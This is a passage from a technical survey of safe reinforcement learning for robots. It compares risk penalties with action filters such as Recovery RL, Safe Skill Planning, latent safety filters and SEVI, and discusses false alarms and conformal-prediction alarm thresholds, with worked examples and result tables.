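Even a well-chosen penalty leaves some risk when the learning algorithm adds a bonus for randomness, as soft actor-critic does. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) notes that without this bonus, a large enough penalty on discounted risk has the same solutions as the constrained problem. With the bonus, the policy never rules out an action completely, so the paper proves only that a large enough penalty brings the policy within any chosen tolerance of safety. For example, if there are two actions and the dangerous one is worse by five times the weight of the bonus, the policy still picks it 0.7% of the time. A larger penalty lowers this figure but never to zero.

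Large penalties also interfere with learning the task. An agent penalised heavily for every early mistake may learn to do nothing before it discovers that the task's reward outweighs the penalties. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses baselines with penalties of 1 and 1,000 per violation. In its quadrotor experiment, these baselines started from a policy that could already follow a path, to avoid poor early exploration. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to prevent excessive caution by exploring with optimistic estimates of both reward and risk, and by raising or lowering the weight on risk depending on whether the risk exceeds the limit. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) increases the predicted cost where its model is uncertain and adjusts the size of the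 increase during training. These methods make the weight easier to set, but the penalty still changes the agent's behaviour only through learning.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a ledge at 3 m/s and the classifier correctly assigns a risk of 0.95 to continuing forward. The penalty lowers the value of that action, so the policy will choose it less often after enough updates, but the robot still keeps going on this run. The stopping rule takes effect immediately, but it only ends the episode. In a simulator, this returns the robot to the start, while a robot on a real floor keeps rolling towards the ledge.

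## Using predicted risk to block or replace actions

An action filter can change the robot's next action, which a penalty or a stopping rule cannot do. It checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out. If the predicted risk is too high, the robot takes a different action, and the hard part is finding a better one.

### Three ways to find a safer action

Suppose the robot is 2.4 m from the ledge and moving toward it at 3 m/s, its controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and the policy proposes to keep that speed. One step later the robot would be 2.1 m away, which is too close to stop in time. It can still stop in time if it brakes with about half its maximum force or more during this step.

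A resampling filter, like the one in SQRL, draws new actions from the policy until one has a predicted risk below a set threshold. It needs a predictor that scores single actions and a policy with some randomness. Every candidate is an action the policy might have taken anyway, so the robot stays close to its task. For the same reason, the filter can miss a safe action that the policy rarely takes. If each draw has a 1% chance of braking hard enough, a filter that stops after 100 draws has a 37% chance of finding no safe action.

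A handover filter gives control to a recovery policy whenever the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. This requires writing or training a second policy, but it lets the robot brake fully even if the task policy never would.

A search filter scores many candidate actions, focuses its search on the less risky ones and carries out one of them. It doesn't need a risk threshold or a second policy, but it may need thousands of predictions per decision. Without a threshold, it keeps lowering the risk even when the first proposed action was already safe enough, which can interfere with the robot's task.

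Suppose the robot is at 2 m, where no action can prevent a fall. A resampling filter with no limit on its draws would never finish. SQRL's original version takes the least risky candidate instead, while ADVICE lets the proposed action through. A handover filter brakes, so the robot goes over the edge at 1 m/s instead of 3 m/s. A search filter returns its best candidate as usual, without indicating that this one is also bad. Which candidate it returns depends on the predictor. If the predictor estimates discounted risk, the search brakes, because braking delays the fall and a later fall has a lower discounted risk. A classifier that predicts only whether a fall will happen gives every action a risk of 1, so the choice is arbitrary.

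*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives conditions under which a filter never leaves a robot without a safe action. It calls a state recoverable if a fixed backup policy, started there, avoids every failure and ends in a set of states where it can stay safe forever, such as standing still on solid floor. The filter accepts an action only if it leads to a recoverable state. If the filter rejects an action, the backup policy acts instead, and its first action leads to another recoverable state because the policy can continue safely from there. A robot that starts in a recoverable state therefore always has a safe action. The proof assumes a deterministic world and a filter that judges recoverability correctly. A learned predictor makes mistakes, so a designer still has to decide what the robot does when the filter rejects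 every action.

### Recovery RL: a second policy for emergencies

Filters that hand control to a backup policy existed before 2020, but they relied on known dynamics or a hand-designed safety controller. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al.) learns both the risk estimate and the recovery policy from data.

The first data comes from scripts that cause violations on purpose. In the navigation tasks, a script places the agent at a random position and steers it into the nearest obstacle. In the Object Extraction task, a robot gripper has to lift a red block from among other blocks without toppling any. The script guides the gripper to the red block and adds random noise to its movements once it gets close. This produced 20,000 transitions, 363 of which contained a violation. The safety critic and the recovery policy train on these transitions before the task policy takes its first step.

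The task policy maximises only the task's reward, while the recovery policy minimises only the critic's risk estimate. Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of the recovery policy. The model-free version is a network that learns to output the action with the lowest estimated risk. The model-based version learns to predict the next state, and at each step it plans 5 to 15 actions ahead to keep the total estimated risk low.

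At every step, the task policy proposes an action. If the action's estimated risk is at most the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action for that step. The critic and both policies keep learning from the new experience.

Each transition goes into two stores, one recording the action the robot took and the other the action the task policy proposed. If the task policy proposes full speed towards the ledge and the recovery policy brakes, the critic and the recovery policy learn from the braking action. The task policy learns from the full-speed action, paired with the state and reward that the braking produced. For the task policy, the filter is part of the environment, where proposing full speed near the ledge makes the robot slow down.

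If the task policy's record also listed "brake", the policy would learn how good braking is but get no evidence about its own proposal, full speed. It could keep overrating and proposing full speed, while the recovery policy kept overruling it. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the relabelling on Object Extraction, the robot rarely completed the task.

With relabelling, the task policy learns that full speed near the ledge is harmless. This is true only while the filter is running, so switching the filter off after training is unsafe. The records also go out of date, because the same proposal leads to a different result as the critic and the recovery policy improve. The paper's informal argument for why the task policy can learn at all relies on the filter staying fixed after its pre-training.

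### How well Recovery RL worked

The six simulated tasks were two point-navigation tasks, a maze, the same kind of maze seen only through camera images, Object Extraction, and a version of that task with a second arm moving through the workspace. Each method ran ten times per task. The score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to both to avoid division by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method.

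The methods compared with Recovery RL included SQRL, RCPO and Lagrangian relaxation. All three used the same pre-trained safety critic as Recovery RL, so the comparison is unusually direct evidence about how to use a risk estimate. The other methods tended to complete about as many tasks but with many more violations. On the two block tasks, however, only the model-based version of Recovery RL did clearly better than the other methods. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning ahead compensates for errors in the critic.

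The comparison favours Recovery RL in one respect. The researchers tuned the risk discount and threshold for their own method, then used the same settings for the others and tuned only the penalty weights. The chosen settings give only a few steps' warning. On Object Extraction, the model-based version used a discount of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35, so even a violation that is certain to happen triggers the recovery policy at most six steps ahead. In the maze, with 0.5 and 0.15, the maximum is two steps. Higher discounts produced high risk estimates across so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

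The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose cable-driven arms are imprecise and delicate. The robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only an overhead camera image. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was three times that of the next best method. It also performed best in a second task with an invisible forbidden zone. These results come from three runs per method, and Recovery RL was compared only with Lagrangian relaxation and an agent with no safety measures.

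In further tests on Object Extraction, removing pre-training sharply reduced performance, while freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pre-training did much less harm. The method still worked well when pre-trained on 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000. If the proportion of violations stayed the same, only about 18 of those 1,000 transitions would include one.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded who was in control when a violation happened. The table gives the share of violations that occurred while the recovery policy was already acting:

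| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Object Extraction with moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not run |

On Object Extraction, the critic nearly always detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the accident, in some cases perhaps because the detection came too late. A better recovery policy would have helped on this task. On the surgical robot, the critic never detected the danger, so a better recovery policy would have made no difference. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a robot with a good critic and a poor recovery policy could call a person for help, although this works only if the robot can hold still and wait.

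### Safe Skill Planning: searching for the least risky skill

Safe Skill Planning (Zhang and Guo, 2026) uses a search filter that searches over skills, here sequences of ten actions. A skill model learns from demonstrations to compress each sequence into a vector of ten numbers and to turn such a vector back into ten actions. The risk predictor takes the current state and a skill vector and estimates the probability of a violation within the skill's ten steps. It trains with the positive-unlabelled loss, first on the demonstrations and then on new experience as well.

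Each decision goes as follows:

1. Take the distribution of skills that the policy proposes in the current state and describe it by a mean and a spread.
2. Draw 512 skills from this distribution and predict the risk of each.
3. Keep the 64 skills with the lowest risk and compute a new mean and spread from them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until six rounds are complete, then draw one skill from the final distribution and carry it out.

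This is the cross-entropy method, a general technique for optimising a function without derivatives. It takes 3,072 predictions per decision, but the robot decides only once every ten steps.

The task's reward affects the choice only through the policy's starting distribution. The search ranks skills by predicted risk regardless of how much the risks differ, so it prefers a risk of 0.001 to 0.002 just as strongly as 0.4 to 0.8. In an empty room, it could discard the skill that leads to the goal for a negligible gain in safety. Running the search only when the risk of the policy's own proposal exceeds a threshold would solve this.

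Zhang and Guo also train the policy on the skill that the robot carried out, without the relabelling that Recovery RL depends on, so the policy may keep proposing skills that the search rejects. The harm is probably limited because the search starts from the policy's own proposals and training includes a term that keeps the policy close to the skills in the demonstrations.

A more serious weakness is that the predictor only estimates risk up to the end of the skill. Suppose the robot is 5 m from the ledge, moving towards it at 3 m/s, and a skill keeps that speed for ten steps of 0.1 seconds. The robot ends 2 m from the ledge without a violation, so the skill's correct predicted risk is 0. But every skill available at the next decision ends in a fall. A predictor that covered 20 steps, with the policy choosing the second ten, would have predicted the fall.

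### Results and ablations

Zhang and Guo tested their method on the simulated Ant, Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid for a million steps each. The rivals were Recovery RL, SMBPO and CPQ, a method that learns from recorded data and blocks policy updates towards actions it considers unsafe. The score is the average reward per step divided by the total number of violations, multiplied by 1,000. The table shows averages over five runs:

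| Method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Skill Planning | 23.5 ± 16.0 | 173.7 ± 28.7 | 8.9 ± 1.9 | 0.72 ± 0.34 |
| Recovery RL | 13.1 ± 13.2 | 146.3 ± 22.0 | 7.1 ± 1.9 | 0.71 ± 0.24 |
| CPQ | 11.8 ± 2.2 | 92.3 ± 44.7 | 6.2 ± 0.7 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |
| SMBPO | 28.7 ± 16.7 | 147.0 ± 37.6 | 5.7 ± 1.2 | 0.69 ± 0.10 |

SMBPO leads on Ant even though its policy there is poor. On Humanoid, Safe Skill Planning leads Recovery RL by 0.01, far less than the spread between runs. Safe Skill Planning's leads over Recovery RL on Cheetah and Hopper are larger, but each is about as large as the spread between runs. If the spreads are standard deviations, as in the paper's plots, five runs are too few to rule out chance for either of these two leads.

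Separate plots of reward and violations show that on Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid, the new method had about as many violations as the next best method, excluding CPQ, which had few violations but learned little. Much of the new method's advantage on these robots therefore comes from higher reward. This is still useful, but someone who saw only the ratio might expect fewer violations.

The ablations on Ant and Hopper support the use of iterative search. One variant drew a single batch of skills from the policy and chose the one with the lowest predicted risk. It earned clearly less reward than the full method, and on Hopper its performance rose quickly and then declined. A variant with no risk predictor did worse still. Zhang and Guo also tracked predicted risk during the search. It levelled off within four rounds on Ant and Cheetah but took more on Hopper. These curves show that the search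 lowers predicted risk effectively. Whether the chosen skills are actually safer depends on the predictor, and searching through thousands of candidates also tends to turn up skills whose risk it underestimates.

Cutting the demonstration data to a tenth lowered the score from 23.5 to 10.1 on Ant and from 8.9 to 4.9 on Hopper. Both reduced scores are below Recovery RL's scores with the full data.

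### Who fell while making the demonstrations?

Zhang and Guo took 100,000 demonstration transitions from an SMBPO agent that had trained for ten million steps, ten times as long as any run in the table. An SMBPO agent starts with no information about which actions are dangerous, so this one must have fallen many times while it learned. Zhang and Guo don't report how many times it fell, and their score leaves out those falls because they count violations only during the new agent's online training. If the demonstrator fell 600 times and the new agent 300 times, counting both would cut the new agent's ratio to a third of its value.

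The omission matters most for the comparison with SMBPO, which had no demonstrations and had to learn from its own falls. CPQ started from the same demonstrations, and Recovery RL also had an offline phase, so the comparison with these two is fairer. Recovery RL's original experiments also left the recorded violations out of the score, but Thananjeyan and colleagues report how many there were for each task.

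Not counting earlier accidents makes sense if the recordings already exist or if one set serves many new tasks. In these experiments, however, an agent already trained for ten million steps on the same simulated robot could have done the task itself. A more convincing test would take the demonstrations from one task and count violations on another, as SQRL's experiments did.

### Latent safety filters

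The filters described so far need a risk predictor that has learned from violations in the real environment or a simulator. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) moves most of this learning into a world model. A world model is a network that turns camera images into a compact internal state, called a latent state, and predicts how actions change it. The goal is to prevent failures that are easy to see but hard to write as a formula, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

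People first label images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns to recognise failure from the latent state. Its output is positive for safe states and negative for failed ones, so it can serve as the margin h in the Hamilton-Jacobi recursion. The algorithm then uses the recursion inside the world model to learn a safety value and a safety policy that keeps this value high. At run time, the world model predicts the latent state the proposed action would lead to. If that state's safety value is above a small positive threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

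The safety value can detect irrecoverable states that the classifier can't. In one simulated run, a robot arm pushed two red blocks too hard while reaching for a green one between them. The safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't recognise the failure until step 28, when they lay on the table.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a simple simulated car, for which they could compute exactly which states were safe and which made failure unavoidable. Working from images, the filter classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a filter given the car's true position. When the world model's training data contained no right turns, the filter marked failure as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could prevent it.

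The block task also compares a filter with a penalty. The task policy had trained with a penalty for toppling a red block, and the filters were added afterwards. Each row covers 50 starting positions:

| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Penalty and safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Penalty and safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
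| Penalty and latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Nakamura and colleagues call the safety-critic filter SQRL, but it switches to a policy that minimises risk, so it works more like Recovery RL. Halving its threshold prevented three more accidents in 50 runs but left 33 more runs unfinished. The latent safety filter did best, though a block still toppled in one run out of five. The table lists only one threshold for this filter, so it doesn't show whether the filter is easier to tune.

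Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of clean lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled. They then tested the filter with a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. Without the filter, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. A careful policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The same filter also stopped a human operator from jerking the bag upwards.

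The filter worked with Skittles bags in new colours and with a new tablecloth, but not with M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With one type of M&M's, it began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. The image encoder probably recognised the new bag as a bag, but the model of how bags move was wrong for it.

Later papers address other limits of latent safety filters. A standard filter protects against one fixed set of failures, but *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify a new one at run time with an image. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model that predicted a robot jumping from a failure to a safe place, which made the safety estimate too high. *When World Models Lie* (2026) makes the filter more cautious when the world model's recent predictions did not match the camera images.

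### When the filter refuses too much

Caution has its own cost, and Mootz and colleagues measured it. A simulated ball had to roll through a U-shaped maze in which a block stood at a random position. They set the threshold of every filter so that it would accept only about 2% of dangerous actions, which makes the filters equally strict about danger and leaves only their false alarms to differ. A refused action led to braking. The contact rates in the table cover 150 episodes, and the other columns cover the 109 episodes in which the goal was reachable:

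| Information the filter uses | Goal reached | Stalled | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| True positions | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| World model's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Same, with safety labels in its training | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder trained for safety | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The world model's latent state did not retain the block's position. Mootz and colleagues tested this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the latent state classified both scenes the same way in every pair. A filter that lacks the block's position must reject many safe pushes if it is to accept few dangerous ones. The separate encoder distinguished the scenes in 86% of the pairs. The experiment used only one maze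 and one world model, but it shows that a stalled robot may need a better representation rather than a looser threshold.

### Failure forecasting with a wrench

Recovery is easiest when the robot can back off and try again. In *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm repeatedly fits a wrench onto a nut, with 1 to 2 mm to spare, and turns it. An insertion fails when the wrench gets stuck or the nut turns under it, and the insertion policy can't recover. These failures usually cause no harm.

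A forecasting model estimates whether the current attempt will succeed. If the probability falls too low, a simple program lifts the wrench towards its starting position for a fixed number of steps, then returns control to the insertion policy. Liu and colleagues compared three forecasts:

- The time-only model looks at the clock. From simulated attempts it knows how often an attempt that has lasted this long still succeeds, and it gives up below 20%.
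- The moving-window model uses recent positions of the wrench and nut to predict when success will come, with the statistics of survival analysis.
- The full-trajectory model uses the same positions to predict whether the attempt will succeed before time runs out.

The policy and the forecasts trained only in simulation, on one size of nut. Liu and colleagues then ran 50 real attempts for each method on each of three sizes:

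| Method | Largest nut | Middle nut | Smallest nut | Successes that needed a retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 94% | 92% | 92% | none |
| Time-only | 100% | 96% | 94% | 14%, 27%, 13% |
| Full-trajectory | 100% | 100% | 96% | 8%, 14%, 2% |

Over all 150 attempts, failures fell from 11 to 5 when a clock triggered retries and to 2 when the learned forecast did. Most of the improvement therefore comes from retrying at all, but the learned forecast also retries less often and finishes sooner than the clock, because it can detect early that an attempt is likely to fail and let a slow but promising one continue. The moving-window model did not run on the real robot, whose controller worked at a different rate from the simulated one. A horizon counted in steps, like a risk discount, covers a different length of time when the control rate changes.

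Small gains in success rate matter when a robot repeats a task many times. If attempts are independent, raising the success rate from 92% to 96% increases the average number of insertions before the first failure from 11.5 to 24, and the chance of completing 20 in a row from 19% to 44%. In real trials of 20 rounds, the robot with recovery also kept going much longer.

### Filters compared with penalties

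A filter can block the first dangerous action a policy proposes, while a penalty only helps once training has changed the policy. A filter also leaves the task's reward alone, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many metres of walking would offset a fall, and the same filter can protect a learned policy or a person with a joystick. Filters also did better in the experiments. Recovery RL outperformed penalties based on the same critic, and the latent safety filter removed almost half of the accidents that remained with a penalty.

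However, if the reward does not penalize triggering the filter, the policy may learn to drive at full speed and rely on the recovery policy to stop. If the recovery policy succeeds 95% of the time, ten such stops carry a 40% chance of at least one accident. A small penalty for each intervention would discourage this reliance.

Handover filters can also switch rapidly between the task policy and the recovery policy. The recovery policy brakes for one step, the risk drops below the threshold, the task policy accelerates, and the risk rises again. The robot then jerks back and forth at the edge of the forbidden region without making progress. Nakamura and colleagues list a related limitation, which is that their filter intervenes only at the last moment and then steers away from danger as hard as it can. Liu and colleagues avoid rapid switching by running the recovery policy for a fixed time,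 30 steps in simulation. Another remedy is to use two thresholds, for example handing over at a risk of 0.3 and returning control only when the risk falls below 0.1.

Lost exploration is harder to fix. Suppose the only way to the goal is through a safe doorway, but the critic wrongly gives it a risk of 0.4. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 always blocks the robot from going through, so no new data corrects the estimate. Under a moderate penalty, a policy that explores would sometimes go through, and each safe passage would lower the estimate. Recovery RL may have lost some exploration this way on the block task with the moving arm, the only simulated task where its success rate was clearly below the best rival's.

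Once a robot has finished learning, lost exploration no longer matters much, so a filter is the better choice as long as its recovery policy works. During training, it makes sense to both filter actions and teach the policy to avoid danger, as SQRL does, because such a policy rarely triggers the filter.

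## When the predictor is wrong

If a filter relies on a wrong risk estimate, it either lets a dangerous action through or blocks a safe one. Estimates go wrong because the training data contains few failures, the robot encounters situations unlike that data, networks give confident answers where they have little data, and the outcomes of blocked actions are never observed.

### Where the errors come from

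Risk is hard to measure when failures are rare, even without a neural network. Suppose a robot has driven past a ledge 100 times without falling. If its true risk of falling were 3% per pass, it would still complete 100 passes without a fall about 5% of the time (0.97^100), so the record can't rule out a risk of nearly 3%. Ruling out a risk of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 passes without a fall. A learned predictor can need fewer because it pools evidence from similar situations, but this only helps if the situations really are similar.

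The situations also change while the robot learns. A robot that first fell at 1 m/s may later drive at 3 m/s because speed earns more reward, so the predictor must estimate risk at a speed for which it has hardly any data. The robot can change as well. Worn brakes can double its stopping distance, but a predictor trained before the wear still rates 3 m/s as safe 3 m from the ledge. Moving from simulation to a real robot is a similar shift, and Liu and colleagues point out that real friction and deformation differ greatly from those in simulation.

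A neural network outputs a risk estimate for every input, and an estimate of 0.02 looks the same whether 10,000 similar cases support it or none do. Underestimates do the most harm, because training for reward pushes the policy towards actions that only look safe. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore deliberately raise their critic's risk estimates.

Finally, when a filter blocks an action or a rule stops an episode, what would have happened stays unknown, so false alarms can go uncorrected, as in the earlier example of the safe doorway.

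### How a false alarm persists

Suppose a robot has to pass through a narrow gap. Early in training it tried ten times and hit the wall four times, so the predictor estimates the risk at 0.4, and a filter with a threshold of 0.3 blocks the gap. The robot meanwhile practises steering elsewhere until its true risk in the gap is only 0.05. In each further round of training, it proposes to enter the gap 20 times. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the predictor be the share of recorded attempts that ended in a collision. Its estimate then depends on how the designer records the blocked attempts:

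| Treatment of the 20 attempts per round | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, all outcomes observed | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Blocked, left out of the record | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Blocked, recorded as unsafe | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Without a filter, the robot hits the wall about once per round and the risk estimate soon drops below the threshold. The filter blocks further attempts, so the record stays at four collisions in ten attempts however long training lasts, even though those collisions came from an earlier, clumsier policy. Recording blocked attempts as unsafe makes the predictor's error worse, because each false alarm then counts as evidence for the next one.

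Recording them as safe would lower the estimate to 0.13 after one round and reopen the gap, which happens to be correct in this case. But if the gap's true risk were 0.4, the robot would hit the wall about 16 times in the following two rounds, and the estimate would still be only 0.29, just under the threshold.

Underestimates tend to be corrected when the robot tries the action and fails, but overestimates above the threshold persist because the filter blocks the action. The errors that survive a long period of filtering are therefore mostly false alarms. One remedy, as for stopped runs, is to let a few blocked attempts go ahead in simulation. In the example, four clean passes would bring the estimate down to 4/14, or 0.29, and reopen the gap. A robot with a true risk of 0.05 has an 81% chance of making four clean passes in a row. If the true risk were 0.4, the four trials would cause 1.6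 collisions on average.

### SEVI: acting on uncertainty as well as risk

A filter could avoid some of these errors if it had a measure of how much data supported each estimate. A common way to estimate this is to train an ensemble of critics and measure how much they disagree. Another is dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Both require several network passes for every decision. *SEVI* uses a single critic that outputs risk and epistemic uncertainty in one pass.

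The critic learns from the usual discounted recursion, with a risk discount of 0.99, but converts each target into log-odds, so that a risk of 0.5 becomes 0 and a risk of 0.9 becomes 2.2. For each state and action, it outputs four numbers: m, ν, α and β. The first is the estimated log-odds of a violation, which converts directly into a risk. The other three give the epistemic uncertainty:

β / (ν(α − 1))

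Here β/(α − 1) is the expected noise in the targets, and ν acts as the number of observations behind the estimate. If the noise is 1, the uncertainty falls from 1 when ν is 1 to 0.1 when ν is 10, just as the variance of an average falls with more observations.

However, the network has to learn ν, which isn't a real count. The loss combines a term for fitting the targets with a penalty of |z − m|(2ν + α), where z is the target in log-odds. The penalty discourages high values of ν, which indicate strong evidence, where the critic's estimate is far off. But it applies only to situations in the training data. Elsewhere, the network extrapolates ν just as it extrapolates the risk.

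The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. For the USB task below, the thresholds are 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. An action with a predicted risk of 0.1 therefore passes if its uncertainty is 0.1 but triggers recovery if its uncertainty is 1. The researchers chose both thresholds before online learning, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs held out of training. Changing both by 20% in either direction changed the success rate by less than 9% on every task. The recovery policy learned from demonstrations in which people steered the robot away from near-failures, 150 for each simulated task and 200 for the real one.

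The paper describes online updates for the task policy only. If the critic stays fixed, new experience can't correct its false alarms, and the task policy has to learn to work around them.

There were two simulated tasks. In Block Plucking, a robot arm removes the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. In Transport Nut, it carries a square nut to a peg and fits it on. On a physical Franka arm, the robot had to pick up a USB connector and plug it in without entering forbidden areas of a motherboard or pressing too hard. Each method trained five times per simulated task and three times on the real arm, for three hours each time. The table gives the final success rate and the average number of unsafe events during training:

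| Method | Block Plucking | Transport Nut | USB insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter (SERL) | 0.67, 270 events | 0.52, 450 events | 0.71, 56 events |
| Penalty for violations (SAC-C) | 0.71, 281 events | 0.55, 410 events | 0.70, 37 events |
| SQRL-style critic with recovery | 0.75, 220 events | 0.61, 358 events | 0.68, 35 events |
| SEVI, risk threshold only | 0.77, 234 events | 0.63, 360 events | 0.66, 32 events |
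| SEVI, both thresholds | 0.81, 154 events | 0.67, 310 events | 0.83, 15 events |

The SQRL-style method uses the same recovery policy as SEVI, so the comparison isolates the decision to intervene. SEVI with only its risk threshold does about as well as the SQRL-style critic, so nearly all the benefit comes from the uncertainty test. The gain is smallest on Transport Nut, where failures can happen while grasping, carrying or fitting the nut. Even on the USB task, there were 15 unsafe events in three hours, an average of one every 12 minutes.

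The researchers also tested the critics separately as detectors of unsafe USB trajectories. The shifted conditions added unfamiliar objects and changed the cables and layout. Calibration error is the average gap between the confidence of predictions and their accuracy.

| Critic | Unsafe detected, normal / shifted | Safe cleared, normal / shifted | Calibration error, normal / shifted | Time per decision |
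|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL-style | 58% / 51% | 81% / 65% | not reported | 2.4 ms |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 67% / 40% | 79% / 77% | 0.29 / 0.13 | 4.2 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 82% / 43% | 75% / 85% | 0.38 / 0.30 | 8.2 ms |
| SEVI | 82% / 57% | 86% / 91% | 0.07 / 0.09 | 2.6 ms |

SEVI is much better calibrated than the ensemble and about three times as fast. But the speed difference hardly matters on this robot, because it acts only ten times a second and even the ensemble uses just 8 of the 100 milliseconds available.

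Under shifted conditions, SEVI missed 43% of the unsafe trajectories. It detected a smaller share of them than under normal conditions and flagged no more of the safe ones, although an uncertainty test should raise more alarms in unfamiliar scenes. By a standard distance measure on the critic's internal features, the shifted scenes lay more than 8.5 from the training data, compared with about 1.2 for normal runs. This simple measure would have caught the shift, which the learned evidence did not fully reflect.

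Under shifted conditions, SEVI cleared 64% of safe trajectories with the risk test alone and 91% with both the risk and uncertainty tests. Adding a second reason for an alarm can't raise that share if everything else stays the same. The two versions must therefore differ in something else, such as their thresholds, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of the uncertainty estimate. In a cleaner test, the critic trained on 20, 100 or 200 failures from one region of the USB task. Its uncertainty in that region fell with more data, as it should.

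### Most alarms are false when failures are rare

A detection rate of 82% and a clearance rate of 86% sound good, but what they mean in practice depends on how common failures are. Out of 1,000 trajectories:

| Share unsafe | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 410 | 70 | 85% |
| 5% | 41 | 133 | 24% |
| 1% | 8 | 139 | 6% |

The first row resembles the data used to set SEVI's thresholds, where half the runs were failures. A designer relying on that data would expect 85% of alarms to be true. If only 5% of trajectories are unsafe in deployment, 24% of alarms are true. As the policy improves, failures become rarer, so the share of true alarms falls even if the predictor stays just as good.

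The alarms are still informative. At a 5% failure rate, only 9 of the 826 trajectories without an alarm are unsafe, or about 1.1%. False alarms do little harm if the robot just backs off for a second, but 174 calls to a human operator for 41 real problems would soon become a nuisance. For half the alarms to be true at the same detection rate, the predictor would have to raise no alarm on nearly 96% of safe trajectories. This is hard because a single alarm at any step flags the whole trajectory. If false alarms are independent, one every 800 steps on average is enough to flag 14% of safe 120-step USB runs.

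### Thresholds with a stated miss rate

A designer may instead want to set the share of dangerous situations that the alarm misses. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can do this for any risk score, even a bad one. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies it to robot warning systems.

Suppose a designer has 19 past situations that led to a violation, none of them used to train the predictor, and sets the alarm threshold at the lowest predicted risk among them. If a new dangerous situation is of the same kind, its predicted risk is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20. The alarm misses it only if it ranks lowest, which has a probability of 1/20, or 5%.

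More generally, with n past failures and a threshold at the k-th lowest risk, the miss rate is at most k/(n + 1). The lowest miss rate this can guarantee without sounding an alarm every time is 1/(n + 1). *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds a warning system for a simulated quadcopter from 25 unsafe trajectories, so its lowest guaranteed rate is 1/26, or 3.8%. The method uses all 25 both to build the classifier and to calibrate it. For a random forest that set aside 10 of them for calibration, the lowest guaranteed rate would be 1/11, or 9%. Adding safe trajectories to the method's data kept the guarantee and reduced false alarms.

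Conformal prediction needs only 19 failures to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, and Luo and colleagues find that about 30 keep false alarms low in practice. By the standard formula they use for comparison, it takes about 600 failures to show with 95% confidence that a fixed alarm's true miss rate is no more than 5 percentage points above its measured rate.

The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee, because the 5% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 19 failures the designer might have collected. With an unlucky set, the threshold is too high. There is a 13.5% chance (0.9^19) that all 19 recorded risks fall in the upper nine tenths of the distribution, in which case the true miss rate is above 10%.

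Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded driving data, where the alarm had to warn that another vehicle would come too close. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the miss rate stayed within the bound and the false alarm rate was well below 1% on one of the two datasets. For a robot gripper, a 5% miss rate came with 11% false alarms, and a 10% miss rate with 4%. When they replaced the gripper's risk score with random numbers, the miss rate still stayed within the bound, but the system raised an alarm for 90% to 95% of the good grasps. A guaranteed miss rate therefore doesn't show that a predictor has learned anything.

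Having too few failures in the data has a similar effect. Luo and colleagues prove that an alarm based on this kind of ranking, with n failures and a guaranteed miss rate of ε, must have a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)ε. With nine failures and a 5% miss rate, at least half of all safe situations set off the alarm.

### Why a learning policy breaks the guarantee

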